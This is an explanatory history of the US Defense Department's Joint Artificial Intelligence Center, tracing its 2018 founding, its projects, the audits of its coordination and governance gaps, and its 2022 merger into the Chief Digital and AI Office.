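# The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, 2018 to 2022, and its absorption into the Chief Digital and AI Office

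## The center's founding, mandate and projects, 2018 to 2021

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the central artificial intelligence office of the US Department of Defense (DoD) from June 2018 to June 2022. Its job was to speed up the military's use of AI and to coordinate the hundreds of AI projects that the armed services and defense agencies were running separately. In 2022 the department merged it into a larger office under a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), and in November 2026 it renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office.

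### Origins

In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel from business, universities and nonprofits that advises the department's leaders, recommended a central AI organization, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. The department began with a smaller team, which Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense and the department's second-ranking official, established on 26 April 2017 by signing the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017).

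Project Maven's first task was to reduce the workload of analysts who watched drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. The team would organize the labeling of footage, build or buy software to detect and classify objects in it, and fit that software into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work put the project under the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence.

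By April 2018 the department had counted 592 projects that involved some form of AI. Michael Griffin, its head of research and engineering, gave Congress that number but doubted that all of them belonged in a central hub, according to Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018).

Patrick Shanahan, Work's successor, ordered the creation of the JAIC in a memorandum of 27 June 2018. He gave the task to Dana Deasy, the Chief Information Officer (CIO), who ran the department's information technology and had arrived from JPMorgan Chase a few weeks before. Deasy had 30 days to propose a first list of projects and 90 days to start them, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO*, which published the memorandum. He missed both deadlines, and the list came out on 28 September, two months late.

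Congress acted seven weeks after the memorandum, through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. Section 238 of the act for fiscal 2019, signed on 13 August 2018, required the Secretary of Defense to name one senior official within a year to coordinate work on AI (Inside Global Tech, *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context*, 2018). It also called for a department-wide definition of AI and a strategic plan for moving the technology into operational use. Section 238 did not create or name the JAIC, and the department gave the senior official's role to the JAIC's director only on 2 October 2019, seven weeks after the deadline.

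The Department of Defense sent Congress a classified AI strategy in June 2018 and released a public summary on 12 February 2019. In the summary, the department defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, and made the JAIC the focal point for carrying out the strategy.

### What the center was to do

The founding memorandum, quoted in the law firm Covington's *Department of Defense Establishes Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2018), set three goals: to accelerate the delivery of AI, scale its effect across the department, and synchronize the department's AI activities.

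The center would take AI that companies and universities had already developed, adapt it to military problems, and deliver it to the units that would use it. Long-term research stayed with Griffin's organization and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

The strategy divided this work into two kinds of project. In a National Mission Initiative, the center led a team on a problem that several services shared. In a Component Mission Initiative, a single service or agency led, and the center helped with tools, advice and sometimes money. Early talks about component projects covered suicide prevention, talent management, preventive medicine, base protection and war planning.

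The center was to scale AI by gathering the data, software tools and standards from each project into a shared cloud platform, later called the Joint Common Foundation, so that new teams could reuse them. It was also to synchronize AI work across the department by keeping track of what others were doing, discouraging duplicate spending and getting the services to use common methods for testing and handling data.

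The center began with only 27 posts, and each document gave it further duties. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) lists these duties by source. Section 238 required the center to write a definition of AI, guidance on what AI information to classify, and ethical and legal policies. The strategy required it to train a workforce and keep a central repository of AI tools. The Deputy Secretary wanted mission initiatives, a cloud environment and a governance framework.

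### The limits on its power

The center reported to the CIO and had no direct line to the Deputy Secretary until Congress gave it one in 2021. Its authority over the rest of the department covered only AI initiatives that cost more than $15 million a year, which the services and agencies had to "coordinate" with the CIO.

The center coordinated the services' AI projects but had no power to approve them. Deasy (2018) said in written testimony to a House subcommittee (*Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*) that the center would not control the execution or funding of the services' projects. Three months later Shanahan (2019), the center's first director, told the Senate the same thing in almost the same words (*Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*). The center could press the owners of large projects to use common tools, share lessons and test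 rigorously. Both officials expected it to take a greater role in the services' programs over time, "when properly resourced".

The strategy said that the most transformative uses of AI would probably come from users in the field, far from any central office, and a center with a veto might have slowed them down. Larry Lewis, who directed a center on AI and autonomy at the research organization CNA, told Breaking Defense that he welcomed the memorandum because the services kept their vital role and the new office would supply experts and shared data. Under this arrangement, the center could deliver projects with its own budget, but it could synchronize other people's projects only if they chose to cooperate.

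### Project Maven stayed where it was

Early press reports described a much larger starting portfolio for the center. Military Times wrote that it would take over Project Maven, and Breaking Defense, citing the memorandum, reported that Maven would be the first National Mission Initiative. The move was newsworthy because Google was withdrawing from its Maven contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against building "warfare technology". Military Times suggested that the move might be a way to continue the project without Google.

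Project Maven never fully moved to the JAIC. The center's first list of initiatives, in September 2018, covered disaster relief and predictive maintenance. Deasy told Congress that December that Maven's efforts "will be included" in a further initiative called Perception, on the analysis of surveillance imagery, and the center's director listed them under it in March 2019. But *Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, on the department's AI strategies and inventory, still listed the project office under the intelligence under secretary. An official in that office had told GAO in January 2021 that the work on satellite and aerial imagery would go to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency by fiscal 2023. The rest would stay with the under secretary through fiscal 2025, and the plan gave the JAIC no role.

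The center therefore began without Maven, the department's best-known AI program, or Maven's funding. Congress provided $250 million for Maven in fiscal 2021, nearly as much as the JAIC's entire budget that year. The center did get reusable software, templates for contracts and testing, and its first director from Maven.

### Staff, money and directors

Patrick Shanahan had identified at least 27 positions to fill. The center at first filled them with people on loan from elsewhere in the department for up to six months. Its deputy director told the DoD Inspector General that the constant turnover would make it hard to carry out the mission. Hiring permanent staff became one of the center's main tasks in its first two years.

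Deasy told the House subcommittee on 11 December 2018 that he had assembled "nearly 30 individuals" and that the center was open for business, according to the House Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019). However, the Inspector General's auditors found that the department missed its deadlines for launching a provisional center, by 1 January 2019, and a fully operational one with permanent staff, by 1 October 2019. By mid-2020 the center had more than 200 staff.

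The center's budget grew from $89 million in fiscal 2019 to $242.5 million in fiscal 2020 and $278.2 million in fiscal 2021, according to GAO, for a total of about $610 million. Futurism reported that in June 2018 the department had told Congress to expect a cost of $1.7 billion over six years, an average of about $280 million a year. The center's budget came close to that average only in fiscal 2021.

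The Senate confirmed the first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the Air Force (no relation to Patrick Shanahan), on 12 December 2018. Shanahan, who had run Project Maven, described the new center to senators as a startup inside the Department of Defense. He retired in June 2020. Nand Mulchandani, the center's chief technology officer, was acting director until Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps took over that October.

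### The mission initiatives

General Shanahan wanted "early, demonstrable wins", and the center's first projects, in maintenance and disaster relief, fit that aim. Both fields had willing users, and a mistake in either would do less damage than one in combat. A JAIC official later told GAO that the department could not rely on low-performing AI in warfighting, because a faulty targeting model might lead to a strike on a civilian. The first projects also had to produce tools and data for the common platform, so the center looked for problems that would recur across the services.

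By June 2021 the center had six initiatives. Joint Warfighting dealt with combat decisions and targeting, and Joint Logistics with maintenance and supply. Joint Information Warfare included cyber defense, and Threat Reduction and Protection included disaster relief. Warfighter Health covered military medicine, and Business Process Transformation covered office work.

The military usually repairs an aircraft on a fixed schedule or after something breaks. Through its predictive maintenance project, the center wanted to estimate how much useful life a part had left, so that mechanics could replace it before it failed and keep more aircraft ready to fly. It started with the H-60 helicopters of the Army and Army special operations forces. General Shanahan explained this choice to the Senate by saying that there was enough data to train the algorithms and that the project would have defined criteria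 for return on investment.

Shanahan did not report any return. The "promising results" he cited in March 2019 came from the Defense Innovation Unit, a separate office that adapts commercial technology, and involved other Air Force and Army equipment. In a blog post six months later, *Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2019) still described better aircraft availability as a goal.

Models of this kind also tend to perform worse in conditions unlike those they were trained on. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (February 2022), a report on AI for weapon systems, gives the example of a maintenance model that learns from vehicles in the desert and may perform worse on vehicles elsewhere. Success with one helicopter fleet therefore would not have shown that the method would work for another.

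By 2021 aircraft maintenance was one line of work within Joint Logistics, and its focus had narrowed to predicting which aircraft would need much more work than expected during scheduled major maintenance. Such aircraft spend longer in the depot and fly less. The team trained models on historic maintenance records to identify them in advance, which would let planners allow for the extra time. It demonstrated the first model on 11 February 2021.

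GAO reports the model's demonstration but gives no error rate, no reduction in delays and no date for regular use. By GAO's account, the model was a prototype in early 2021. A fair test would compare its predictions with what the depots later found and with planners' existing estimates.

**Disaster relief.** Responders need to know quickly where a hurricane has caused damage or where a wildfire is moving. The center adapted Maven's tools to find this information in aerial and satellite images. The intended users were the federal, state and local agencies that lead the response, with the military in a supporting role.

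Starting from Maven had a practical advantage because its team had already done some of the work of preparing training data. Lisa Porter, Griffin's deputy, explained at the December 2018 hearing that this work takes an enormous amount of human labor, and that algorithms trained on internet images generally do worse on images from drones or satellites. More work remained, since software trained to spot vehicles must still be trained to recognize a fire line or a flooded road.

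General Shanahan told senators in March 2019 that the center was already applying these tools to field AI for wildfires and hurricanes. In September he wrote, more cautiously, that it was "testing solutions", which suggests trials alongside responders rather than a system they relied on. Neither statement included figures for time saved or the software's accuracy.

A third early project, Cyber Sensemaking, was meant to find skilled intruders inside the department's networks. The center was shaping it with US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency in early 2019. In September, the center was still "exploring methods" to recognize threats faster.

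**Joint Warfighting.** The center shifted its focus to combat in fiscal 2020. General Shanahan announced that its main project for the year would be "AI for Maneuver and Fires", which covered merging intelligence with operational data, developing targets, running command centers, using swarms of autonomous systems, and cutting the time between detecting a target and firing on it. The users would be commanders and their staffs, and the data would have to come from sensors and systems belonging to different services.

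In May 2020 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton won a contract to support this work, valued at $800 million in trade press headlines collected in the ALS Resume Wiki's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*. That is more than the center's total budget for fiscal 2019 to 2021, so the figure is probably a ceiling on several years of orders rather than money spent. The contract shows how far the center's ambitions had moved from helicopter parts, but not whether any system worked.

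Smart Sensor, a video-processing system mounted on a drone, is the clearest example of the center's combat work. The center trained it to recognize threats and immediately send the relevant footage to analysts. Maven began with a similar problem in 2017, but Smart Sensor's software runs on the aircraft. The center committed about $50 million to Smart Sensor in fiscal 2021, nearly a fifth of its budget, and intended the system to work on other aircraft as well.

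GAO still called Smart Sensor a prototype in February 2022. Most of the department's AI for warfighting was in development at the time, and the few systems GAO found in operation included those from Project Maven.

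## The audits of 2020 and 2022, and the change of role between them

While the center built its prototypes, outside reviewers examined its other job, coordinating AI across the department, and found it poorly equipped for that work. Between the first and last reviews, the center shifted from building its own AI to helping other offices build theirs, and Congress raised its standing.

### A mandate without the power to carry it out

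Section 238 also required a study of the department's AI work. In December 2018 General Shanahan asked the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, to carry it out. The researchers conducted 68 interviews in government and 34 in companies and universities, and studied how the department had adopted earlier technologies. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) concluded that the department was "significantly challenged" in all six areas assessed, including organization, data and talent.

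The researchers found that the limits on the center's power made it much harder to spread AI across the department. The center could catalogue other offices' projects, but the researchers doubted that this would help. Many of the people they interviewed were unsure what the center was for. The strategy had no baselines or measures of progress, and the center had no five-year plan.

Tarraf and colleagues suggested two remedies. The first was to give the JAIC authority over budgets and staff in the services. This would probably need an act of Congress, and it ran against a reform that took effect in 2018, in which Congress had deliberately returned authority over purchasing to the services. The second was to create a council of the JAIC's director and one AI leader from each service, together with a stronger central AI office inside each service, which needed no new law.

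The case for central control came largely from interviews with companies, and the researchers conceded that the Defense Department is more like a conglomerate than a single large firm. The JAIC also sponsored the study that recommended strengthening it. But GAO, which works for Congress, later found that other offices' duties toward the JAIC were still undefined.

*The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), a later summary of the study, estimated that office uses such as managing health records could spread across the department within five years. Tools that support analysts, such as Project Maven, would mostly take five to ten years, and most AI in weapons more than ten. The study therefore advised the center to concentrate its first five-year plan on office uses, but the center was already moving toward combat uses.

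Breaking Defense (2019) expected Congress to consider strengthening the JAIC when it drafted the defense bill for fiscal 2021.

### Missing rules and a missed deadline

The DoD Inspector General began an audit in April 2019, intending to look for gaps in how the department governed and protected its AI. The auditors found no department-wide rules to audit, so they examined the department's progress in writing them instead. They interviewed officials in the services and agencies and compared their answers with RAND's findings.

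They concluded that by March 2020 the center had taken "few steps" toward a governance framework, meaning common standards and priorities for AI projects. Six elements were missing:

- a standard definition of AI, with a yearly review
- a security classification guide, so that projects would know which data to protect
- a reliable way to count and track AI projects
- a central place to share data and tools
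- standards for legal and privacy questions, such as who is responsible if an AI-controlled vehicle makes a fatal mistake
- a strategy for getting the services to work together on similar projects

The auditors found that the Marine Corps was developing AI to identify marines at risk of suicide while the Army was using data analysis for suicide prevention. They suggested that the two could build one system for all the services.

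The Deputy Secretary had given the center until 30 March 2020 to deliver a formal AI policy, a division of responsibilities and a governance structure. JAIC officials acknowledged that they would miss the date. They said they had lacked the authority to coordinate AI across the department until October 2019, when the Deputy Secretary named their director the senior official for AI. Until then they had concentrated on hiring, mission initiatives and ethical principles.

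This defense is only partly convincing. Without formal authority, the center could not make a service report its projects or follow a common standard. But the CIO had said in May 2019 that the center would develop the framework. The center could have drafted rules before it had the power to enforce them.

The CIO, replying for the JAIC, objected that the audit did not fully reflect the center's recent work, including a plan for a senior steering group, a working group and nine subcommittees. He accepted most of the recommendations at least in part. He proposed limiting the classification guide to data the JAIC produced or modified, but the auditors rejected this because section 238 called for guidance on all the department's AI activities.

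In July 2021 officials told GAO that they had closed or resolved the governance recommendations. The DoD Inspector General calls a recommendation "closed" when auditors have verified the corrective action, but "resolved" when managers have only agreed to act or proposed a suitable remedy. The officials' statement therefore does not show that all six elements existed by then.

### What counts as AI

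A technical manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory told the auditors that a missile project was an AI project because it used autonomous technology and algorithms. The project's own manager called it an autonomy project rather than an AI project, and said it used predefined flight formations.

Five offices gave the auditors a definition of AI, and each definition was different. The Army's required a system that could learn on its own. The Strategic Capabilities Office's was "the rapid use of broad information to inform analytic decision making", which is broad enough that it could include ordinary spreadsheet software. The auditors argued that the department needed a standard definition to account for and govern its AI investments.

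Tarraf and colleagues had argued that a single definition of AI would not help. A definition that refers to human intelligence is too vague to sort investments and encourages hype. One that lists techniques goes out of date as what people call AI changes, and one that lists capabilities has a similar problem. The researchers still wanted the department to agree on what to count as AI for particular purposes, such as tracking investments or planning for staff.

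The CIO cited this argument but also said the department already had a definition in its 2018 strategy. The auditors replied that nobody had told the services and agencies of that decision. GAO later identified a memorandum of 4 March 2020 that announced it to the service secretaries, among others. The memorandum had little effect. In a 2021 GAO survey, 24 percent of respondents said they used the strategy's definition, while 50 percent used one from a law Congress had since passed.

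An official definition was not enough. The strategy's wording would not have settled the missile dispute either, because flying in formation normally takes human intelligence, but a machine can also do it by following a fixed script. Still, the auditors were right that the department needed a working test, as the center found when it tried to list the department's AI projects.

### Weak security at the services and contractors

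The DoD Inspector General's second finding concerned the services and contractors, not the JAIC. The auditors chose six of the 446 AI projects they had identified and checked how well the people running them protected the data. Four belonged to the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, and two to contractors.

All six had weaknesses. Two of the services' projects did not enforce strong passwords, two did not review their networks for unusual activity, and three lacked some physical safeguards. One contractor's virus scans skipped subfolders, and the other contractor did not scan its network for vulnerabilities. A Marine Corps analyst saw no threat to his project because its systems were not connected to the internet and he trusted the people working on it. The auditors replied that insiders could also steal or sabotage data.

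The six projects were not a statistical sample, so the results do not show how common such weaknesses were among the other 440. The auditors addressed their security recommendations to the services and the two offices that oversaw the contractors.

### From building AI to helping others build it

General Groen announced a new direction, "JAIC 2.0", on 6 November 2020, about a month after he became director. The center would move from developing products to "broad enablement" of the services and combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations), according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's artificial intelligence hub shifts its approach to now seek out problems* (2020).

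According to Federal News Network, Groen said the center had developed more than 30 AI products in its first phase. It would now look for other offices' problems and send "flyaway teams" to help those offices understand their data and prepare it for AI. The center would still build some products, but Groen wanted "a tide that raises all boats", as quoted in TFiR's *JAIC aims to be DoD's AI transformation hub*.

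The change suited the center, which could not give orders to the services. Shared tools and advice can help many more projects than a maintenance model for one helicopter fleet. But the center now depended even more on other offices' willingness to work with it.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018, gave similar advice in its final report in March 2021, four months after Groen's announcement. According to GAO, the commission recommended that the department build a "digital ecosystem" with shared places to develop and test AI and store data. The report supported the new direction but came too late to have prompted it.

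Congress strengthened the center through the fiscal 2021 NDAA. Section 232 required the director to report directly to the Deputy Secretary for two years. Section 808 gave the director authority to sign up to $75 million in new contracts over fiscal 2021 to 2025. That averages $15 million a year, about 5 percent of the center's fiscal 2021 budget. The Defense Information Systems Agency had awarded a $106 million contract for the center's shared platform in August 2020, TFiR reported. That contract would have exceeded the new limit.

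Neither provision gave the director power over the services' AI budgets, the first remedy RAND proposed. The Deputy Secretary added a narrower power in a September 2021 memorandum, which authorized the director to obtain and reuse data and AI models from across the department.

### The Joint Common Foundation

The shared platform, the Joint Common Foundation, was central to the new role. One official described it to GAO as an "AI sandbox". Before it existed, each AI program had to build its own computing environment. With the platform, anyone with a standard department identity card could log in to a secure workspace and build on other teams' work.

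The center began work on the platform in 2019 and opened it in March 2021 on Amazon's cloud service, adding Microsoft's in May. This first version handled only unclassified material, so a team could not use it for classified surveillance video. The center planned to add classified data by 2023.

Progress then slowed, which officials blamed on the pandemic, budget problems and the cancellation of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, a department-wide cloud project reportedly worth $10 billion. They had promised a roadmap for the platform by August 2021 but had not finished it by November, and they had no date for full operation. The department had not decided which offices would have to use the platform, and some services already had their own. Still, 12 of the 39 organizations in GAO's survey called the platform one of their most important joint activities with the JAIC.

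By January 2023 the department had merged the key parts of the Joint Common Foundation into Advana, a department-wide system for analyzing data. In September 2025 the CDAO confirmed to GAO that the department had ended support for the platform and was using other tools for the same purpose.

### Plans without costs or risks

GAO published its review of the department's AI planning in March 2022, three months before the JAIC closed. The review used ten criteria for a complete strategy. Two analysts scored each document separately, and a third settled their differences without knowing who had given which score.

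The 2018 AI strategy met four criteria fully and six partly. GAO then scored nine related plans from the department and the services:

| Criterion | Plans that met it fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and objectives | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Workforce | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Mission statement | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Roles and coordination | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethical values | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Problem, scope and method | 2 | 6 | 1 |
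| Milestones and performance measures | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| External factors | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Risk | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Resources and investments | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Every plan had goals, but none fully covered the cost of reaching them or the risks. A Navy official said the Navy had too little AI in use to judge the risks. An Army official said that Army strategies do not usually contain performance measures. The department had also never told the services what the plans should contain. In its only instruction, a memorandum of September 2018, it simply ordered them to write plans.

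### Why nobody could say what the department spent

In December 2020 Congress, worried about poor coordination among the department's many AI programs, gave the JAIC 120 days to list them all with their funding. The center delivered its first inventory in April 2021, listing 685 budget accounts that included AI work.

The inventory left out all classified activities. It also left out work paid for with operations and maintenance funds, including the JAIC's own operating budget, because the center could not yet search those budget documents by computer. Officials could not estimate how many activities were missing.

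The inventory also gave no total for spending. The department's budget has no separate line for AI, which is usually one part of a larger system. For example, if the Navy buys a ship with software that recognizes other vessels, the budget may show the price of the ship but not of the software. The department's rules for reporting information technology spending did not cover such software either, because they exempted technology inside weapon systems. Offices also disagreed about what counted as AI, so they would not have counted the same things.

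The department's budget requests listed $841 million for AI in fiscal 2021 and $874 million in fiscal 2022. A JAIC official told GAO that these sums covered the center's budget and only some of the department's other AI investments.

The project counts also do not show how fast the work was growing. The department counted 592 projects in 2018, the Inspector General counted 446 in 2019, and the JAIC counted 685 accounts in 2021, but they used different methods. Without complete information, Congress could not tell whether two services were paying for the same thing. The JAIC told Congress that it could not identify projects that addressed similar problems.

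### Cooperation without clear duties

Between June and October 2021, GAO surveyed 39 organizations about how they worked together on AI, and 54 of the 61 people it contacted replied. Of those who replied, 94 percent relied on informal discussions with at least one partner. Respondents from 20 organizations said unclear roles and responsibilities made cooperation harder. Respondents reported 101 working relationships with the JAIC and rated 49 percent of them in the lower half of a four-point scale, as cooperation to "little" or "some" extent.

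These ratings are personal impressions, but the department's documents supported them. GAO compared the department's practices with seven that help agencies work together: setting measurable outcomes, bridging different cultures, sustaining leadership, clarifying roles, including the right participants, providing resources and putting agreements in writing. The department only partly met each of the seven. An official in the intelligence under secretary's office said that the services and agencies had poor attendance at the JAIC's subcommittees. The department had not specified who had to work with the center.

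### What became of the recommendations

GAO made seven recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. By August 2026 GAO had closed six as implemented:

| Recommendation | Status | The department's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all the elements of a complete strategy in future AI plans | Closed | Issued a new AI strategy in November 2023 |
| Set a procedure for reviewing the strategy | Closed | Introduced a yearly review in March 2024 |
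| Write a full plan for the AI inventory and budget data | Closed | Produced a roadmap after a White House order of October 2023 |
| Define outcomes and measure progress | Closed | Named outcomes in 2023 and a process for measuring them in 2024 |
| Write a roadmap for the Joint Common Foundation | Closed | Wrote a roadmap for moving key parts to Advana, and later adopted other tools |
| Establish common AI terms | Closed | Issued a memorandum on terminology in September 2023 |
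| Define the roles of the services and other offices in joint AI work | Open | Expects to finish the rules by April 2027 |

Most of the closures were based on documents rather than results. GAO closed the inventory recommendation because the department had a plan for collecting the data, not because it had produced a spending total. The open recommendation concerns what the services must do when the central AI office asks for their cooperation, a problem that RAND described in 2019, before most of the center's projects had begun.

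## The merger into the Chief Digital and AI Office, and the successor's record to 2026

While GAO was surveying the department's AI offices in the summer of 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks was considering whether to combine some of them.

### The four offices

The JAIC was one of four offices near the top of the department that worked on data, software or AI. Each answered to a different official:

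| Office | Its work | Reported in 2021 to |
|---|---|---|
| JAIC | Helped the services adopt AI and built some AI itself | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Defense Digital Service | Fixed urgent software and security problems | Secretary of Defense |
| Chief Data Officer | Set rules for managing and sharing data | CIO |
| Office of Advancing Analytics (Advana) | Ran a platform that gathered data from across the department for analysis | Comptroller, the chief financial officer |

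The Defense Digital Service valued its independence. Defense Secretary Ash Carter created it in 2015 and staffed it with engineers from companies such as Google and Facebook, according to The Record's *DoD reshuffles tech oversight*. In 2016 it ran "Hack the Pentagon", which rewarded outsiders for finding flaws in the department's websites, and they found nearly 140. By late 2021 the service had about 80 people.

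### From a data memorandum to a merger

In May 2021 Hicks issued a memorandum on making better use of the department's data. She asked the Chief Data Officer to consider whether his post should be independent of the CIO, and how to consolidate the data projects in the Secretary's office, according to GovConWire (2021).

David Spirk, the Chief Data Officer, described the next steps to reporters in January 2022 (Defense Writers Group, 2022). The staff wrote an assessment and briefed Hicks, who had outside firms review it and draft their own proposals. A few months later she called Spirk, General Groen of the JAIC and Katie Olson of the Defense Digital Service to tell each of them she had decided to create a new office.

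Hicks announced the decision in a memorandum dated 8 December 2021. Starting 1 February 2022, a Chief Digital and AI Officer would report directly to her. The officer's organization would succeed the JAIC, and the officer would supervise the Defense Digital Service. The Chief Data Officer would work with the new organization but keep reporting through the CIO, as the NDAA for fiscal 2020 required.

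At this point Hicks planned to put the offices under one official without dissolving them. The department was not yet considering combining them, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon adds new top AI role* (2021). A senior official told reporters that the three existing leaders would stay.

Hicks went further in two memoranda of 1 February 2022. In the first, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), she gave the CDAO control over the offices' staff and resources, as far as the law allowed. She also added Advana, which the December memorandum had not mentioned. The CDAO would write strategy and policy for data and AI, remove obstacles to their use, build shared digital infrastructure, and spread tools that had already worked. Hicks wanted a charter setting out the office's duties and powers ready for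 her approval by 1 June. John Sherman, the CIO, would run the CDAO until she found a permanent head.

The second memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), divided the work among senior officials. The CIO kept networks, cloud computing and cybersecurity. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would lead AI policy from basic research to developmental prototypes. The CDAO would take over from operational prototypes onward and lead the forces' adoption of AI.

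On 1 June 2022 the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the Advana office stopped being independent bodies. Their staff stayed with the CDAO but no longer worked in separate offices, according to Breaking Defense's *Say goodbye to JAIC and DDS*. Groen had just announced his retirement. Craig Martell, who had led machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft, started as the CDAO's permanent head on 6 June.

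The JAIC's reporting line moved from the CIO to the Deputy Secretary in 2021, although the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) attributes that change to the merger. For JAIC staff, the merger added a supervisor between them and Deputy Secretary Hicks. Advana gained more, because its new chief reported directly to her and had a department-wide mandate.

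### The reasons for the merger

A senior official told reporters in December 2021 that the department had let the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the Chief Data Officer work "as if the others don't exist", Federal News Network reported. As a result, the official said, the offices did not combine their work, and nobody set priorities where their projects overlapped or left gaps.

According to Nextgov's *DOD to Hire First-Ever Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, the official wanted the three to build a common "tech stack" of data, software and AI layers that work together. The department needed this for its plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. The official added that companies commonly separate data and AI from the CIO's work, a split that would let the Pentagon's CIO concentrate on networks and cybersecurity.

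The argument for joining data and AI was the strongest. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *Two Cheers for the Department of Defense's New Data and Artificial Intelligence Leadership Initiative* pointed out that preparing and managing data takes more time than any other part of developing an algorithm. Much of the department's data was unlabeled and locked in separate systems.

However, the official exaggerated how isolated the offices were. Spirk told reporters that he and the JAIC had together launched the AI and Data Accelerator, a project to help the combatant commands use their data. The merger also covered only a small part of the department's AI work and would not coordinate the rest. The analytics company Govini had counted at least 15 organizations in the department that invested in AI or related technology.

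The case for including the Defense Digital Service was weaker. Thomas Kelly, a former Army official who had supported the service's work there, told The Record that the service's job was "to do things" and that the JAIC "isn't building software". He was wrong about the JAIC, which had developed more than 30 AI products by Groen's count. But the service did a different kind of work, and Kelly asked why anyone would change something that was working well. Another former official warned that tighter control would destroy the service's capacity to innovate. The department responded in December that the service would remain a "digital fire brigade" while the CDAO spread its best solutions, but six months later the service was no longer a separate organization.

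### What insiders and the press said of the JAIC

The JAIC's own directors thought it had prepared the ground but had more to prove. When General Shanahan left in June 2020, he said that the foundations were in place and that the center had to deliver over the next one to two years, according to C4ISRNET's *Interim director takes over Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*. Groen, his successor, said the following spring that the move to "JAIC 2.0" had brought more unity to the department's AI projects. But he asked himself whether it was moving fast enough: "I lay awake at night and say the answer is no." (FedScoop's *Six months into JAIC 2.0* reported the remark.)

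Robert Work, who had set up Project Maven, thought the center needed stronger authority over all of the department's AI projects, according to FedScoop's *JAIC needs enhanced authorities to coordinate DOD AI efforts, Bob Work says*.

CFR's *Why DoD's New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence Should Enhance National Defense*, published in March 2022, gave the most detailed assessment of the JAIC. It credited the center with putting AI on the department's agenda, teaching staff about it and encouraging the services to invest, but did not praise any system that the center had put into use. It also judged that the JAIC had too many jobs. The center advised others, funded research and built its own tools, and arguably became "not policy-focused enough to lead on policy" while lacking the technical strength to lead on algorithms.

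Both critics and admirers of the center supported the merger. Tadjdeh (2022) reports in *Algorithmic Warfare* that Shanahan called the new post a natural evolution because the offices all dealt with the same problems of software, data and AI. Representative Jim Langevin, who chaired the House subcommittee on cyber issues, said it would begin to remove bureaucratic barriers in the department.

Several senior technology officials, including Spirk, left the department around this time and complained about its slow progress. Martell called their criticism "valid" in Bloomberg News' *Pentagon's New AI Chief Vows to Crack 'Bureaucratic Inertia' on Tech Advances* (2022). But they were criticizing the whole department, and Spirk said the reorganization was what it needed.

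### Whether criticism led to the merger

RAND and the Inspector General described poor coordination in 2019 and 2020. Hicks gave a similar reason for the merger in her December 2021 memorandum, writing that the department needed "stronger alignment and synchronization". GAO's critical report cannot have caused the merger, because it was published in March 2022, three months after Hicks had announced her decision.

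Neither Spirk nor the official who briefed reporters mentioned those reviews. Spirk traced the decision to the May 2021 data memorandum and the assessment that followed. The official cited market research, industry practice and competition with China. In 2024 the CDAO's policy chief wrote that one motive had been the department's failure to get the full benefits of AI, but he did not cite an audit either.

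The evidence suggests that the merger began as a plan to reorganize data work and grew to include the JAIC. Spirk, who ran the data office, had an interest in presenting it that way, but he had taken part in the process and gave his account only a month after the announcement. Earlier criticism may have made Hicks more willing to act, but no public statement from her or her staff at the time shows that it did.

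### A charter more than two years late

The CDAO was supposed to end confusion about who did what. The DoD Inspector General examined its progress between January 2023 and June 2024 and published the findings in November 2024 in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office...*. The charter that Hicks wanted by June 2022 was still a draft in June 2024. Officials blamed the number of offices they had to consult and a shortage of staff to publish policy.

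More than 60 directives and other official documents still assigned duties to the four old offices. The draft charter and the policy that would accompany it dealt with only six of those documents.

The CDAO and the CIO also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped. Two memoranda that Hicks signed on the same day in February 2022 had left room for this dispute. In one she told the CDAO to create digital infrastructure, and in the other she left "core infrastructure", including the cloud, with the CIO. During the evaluation the two offices began to clarify their roles. The CIO handed over two policies on data sharing, and the offices started work on a database of AI spending.

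The CDAO conceded that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI, but blamed the department's separate, poorly connected organizations. It said the lack of a formal plan for its 2023 AI strategy was not a cause, because it was already following written guidance. The Inspector General replied that the evaluation had found no evidence for the CDAO's explanation. The evaluators had also planned to study how the office bought and developed AI, but they narrowed their work to strategy and policy, so their findings do not show whether the CDAO delivered better tools than the JAIC.

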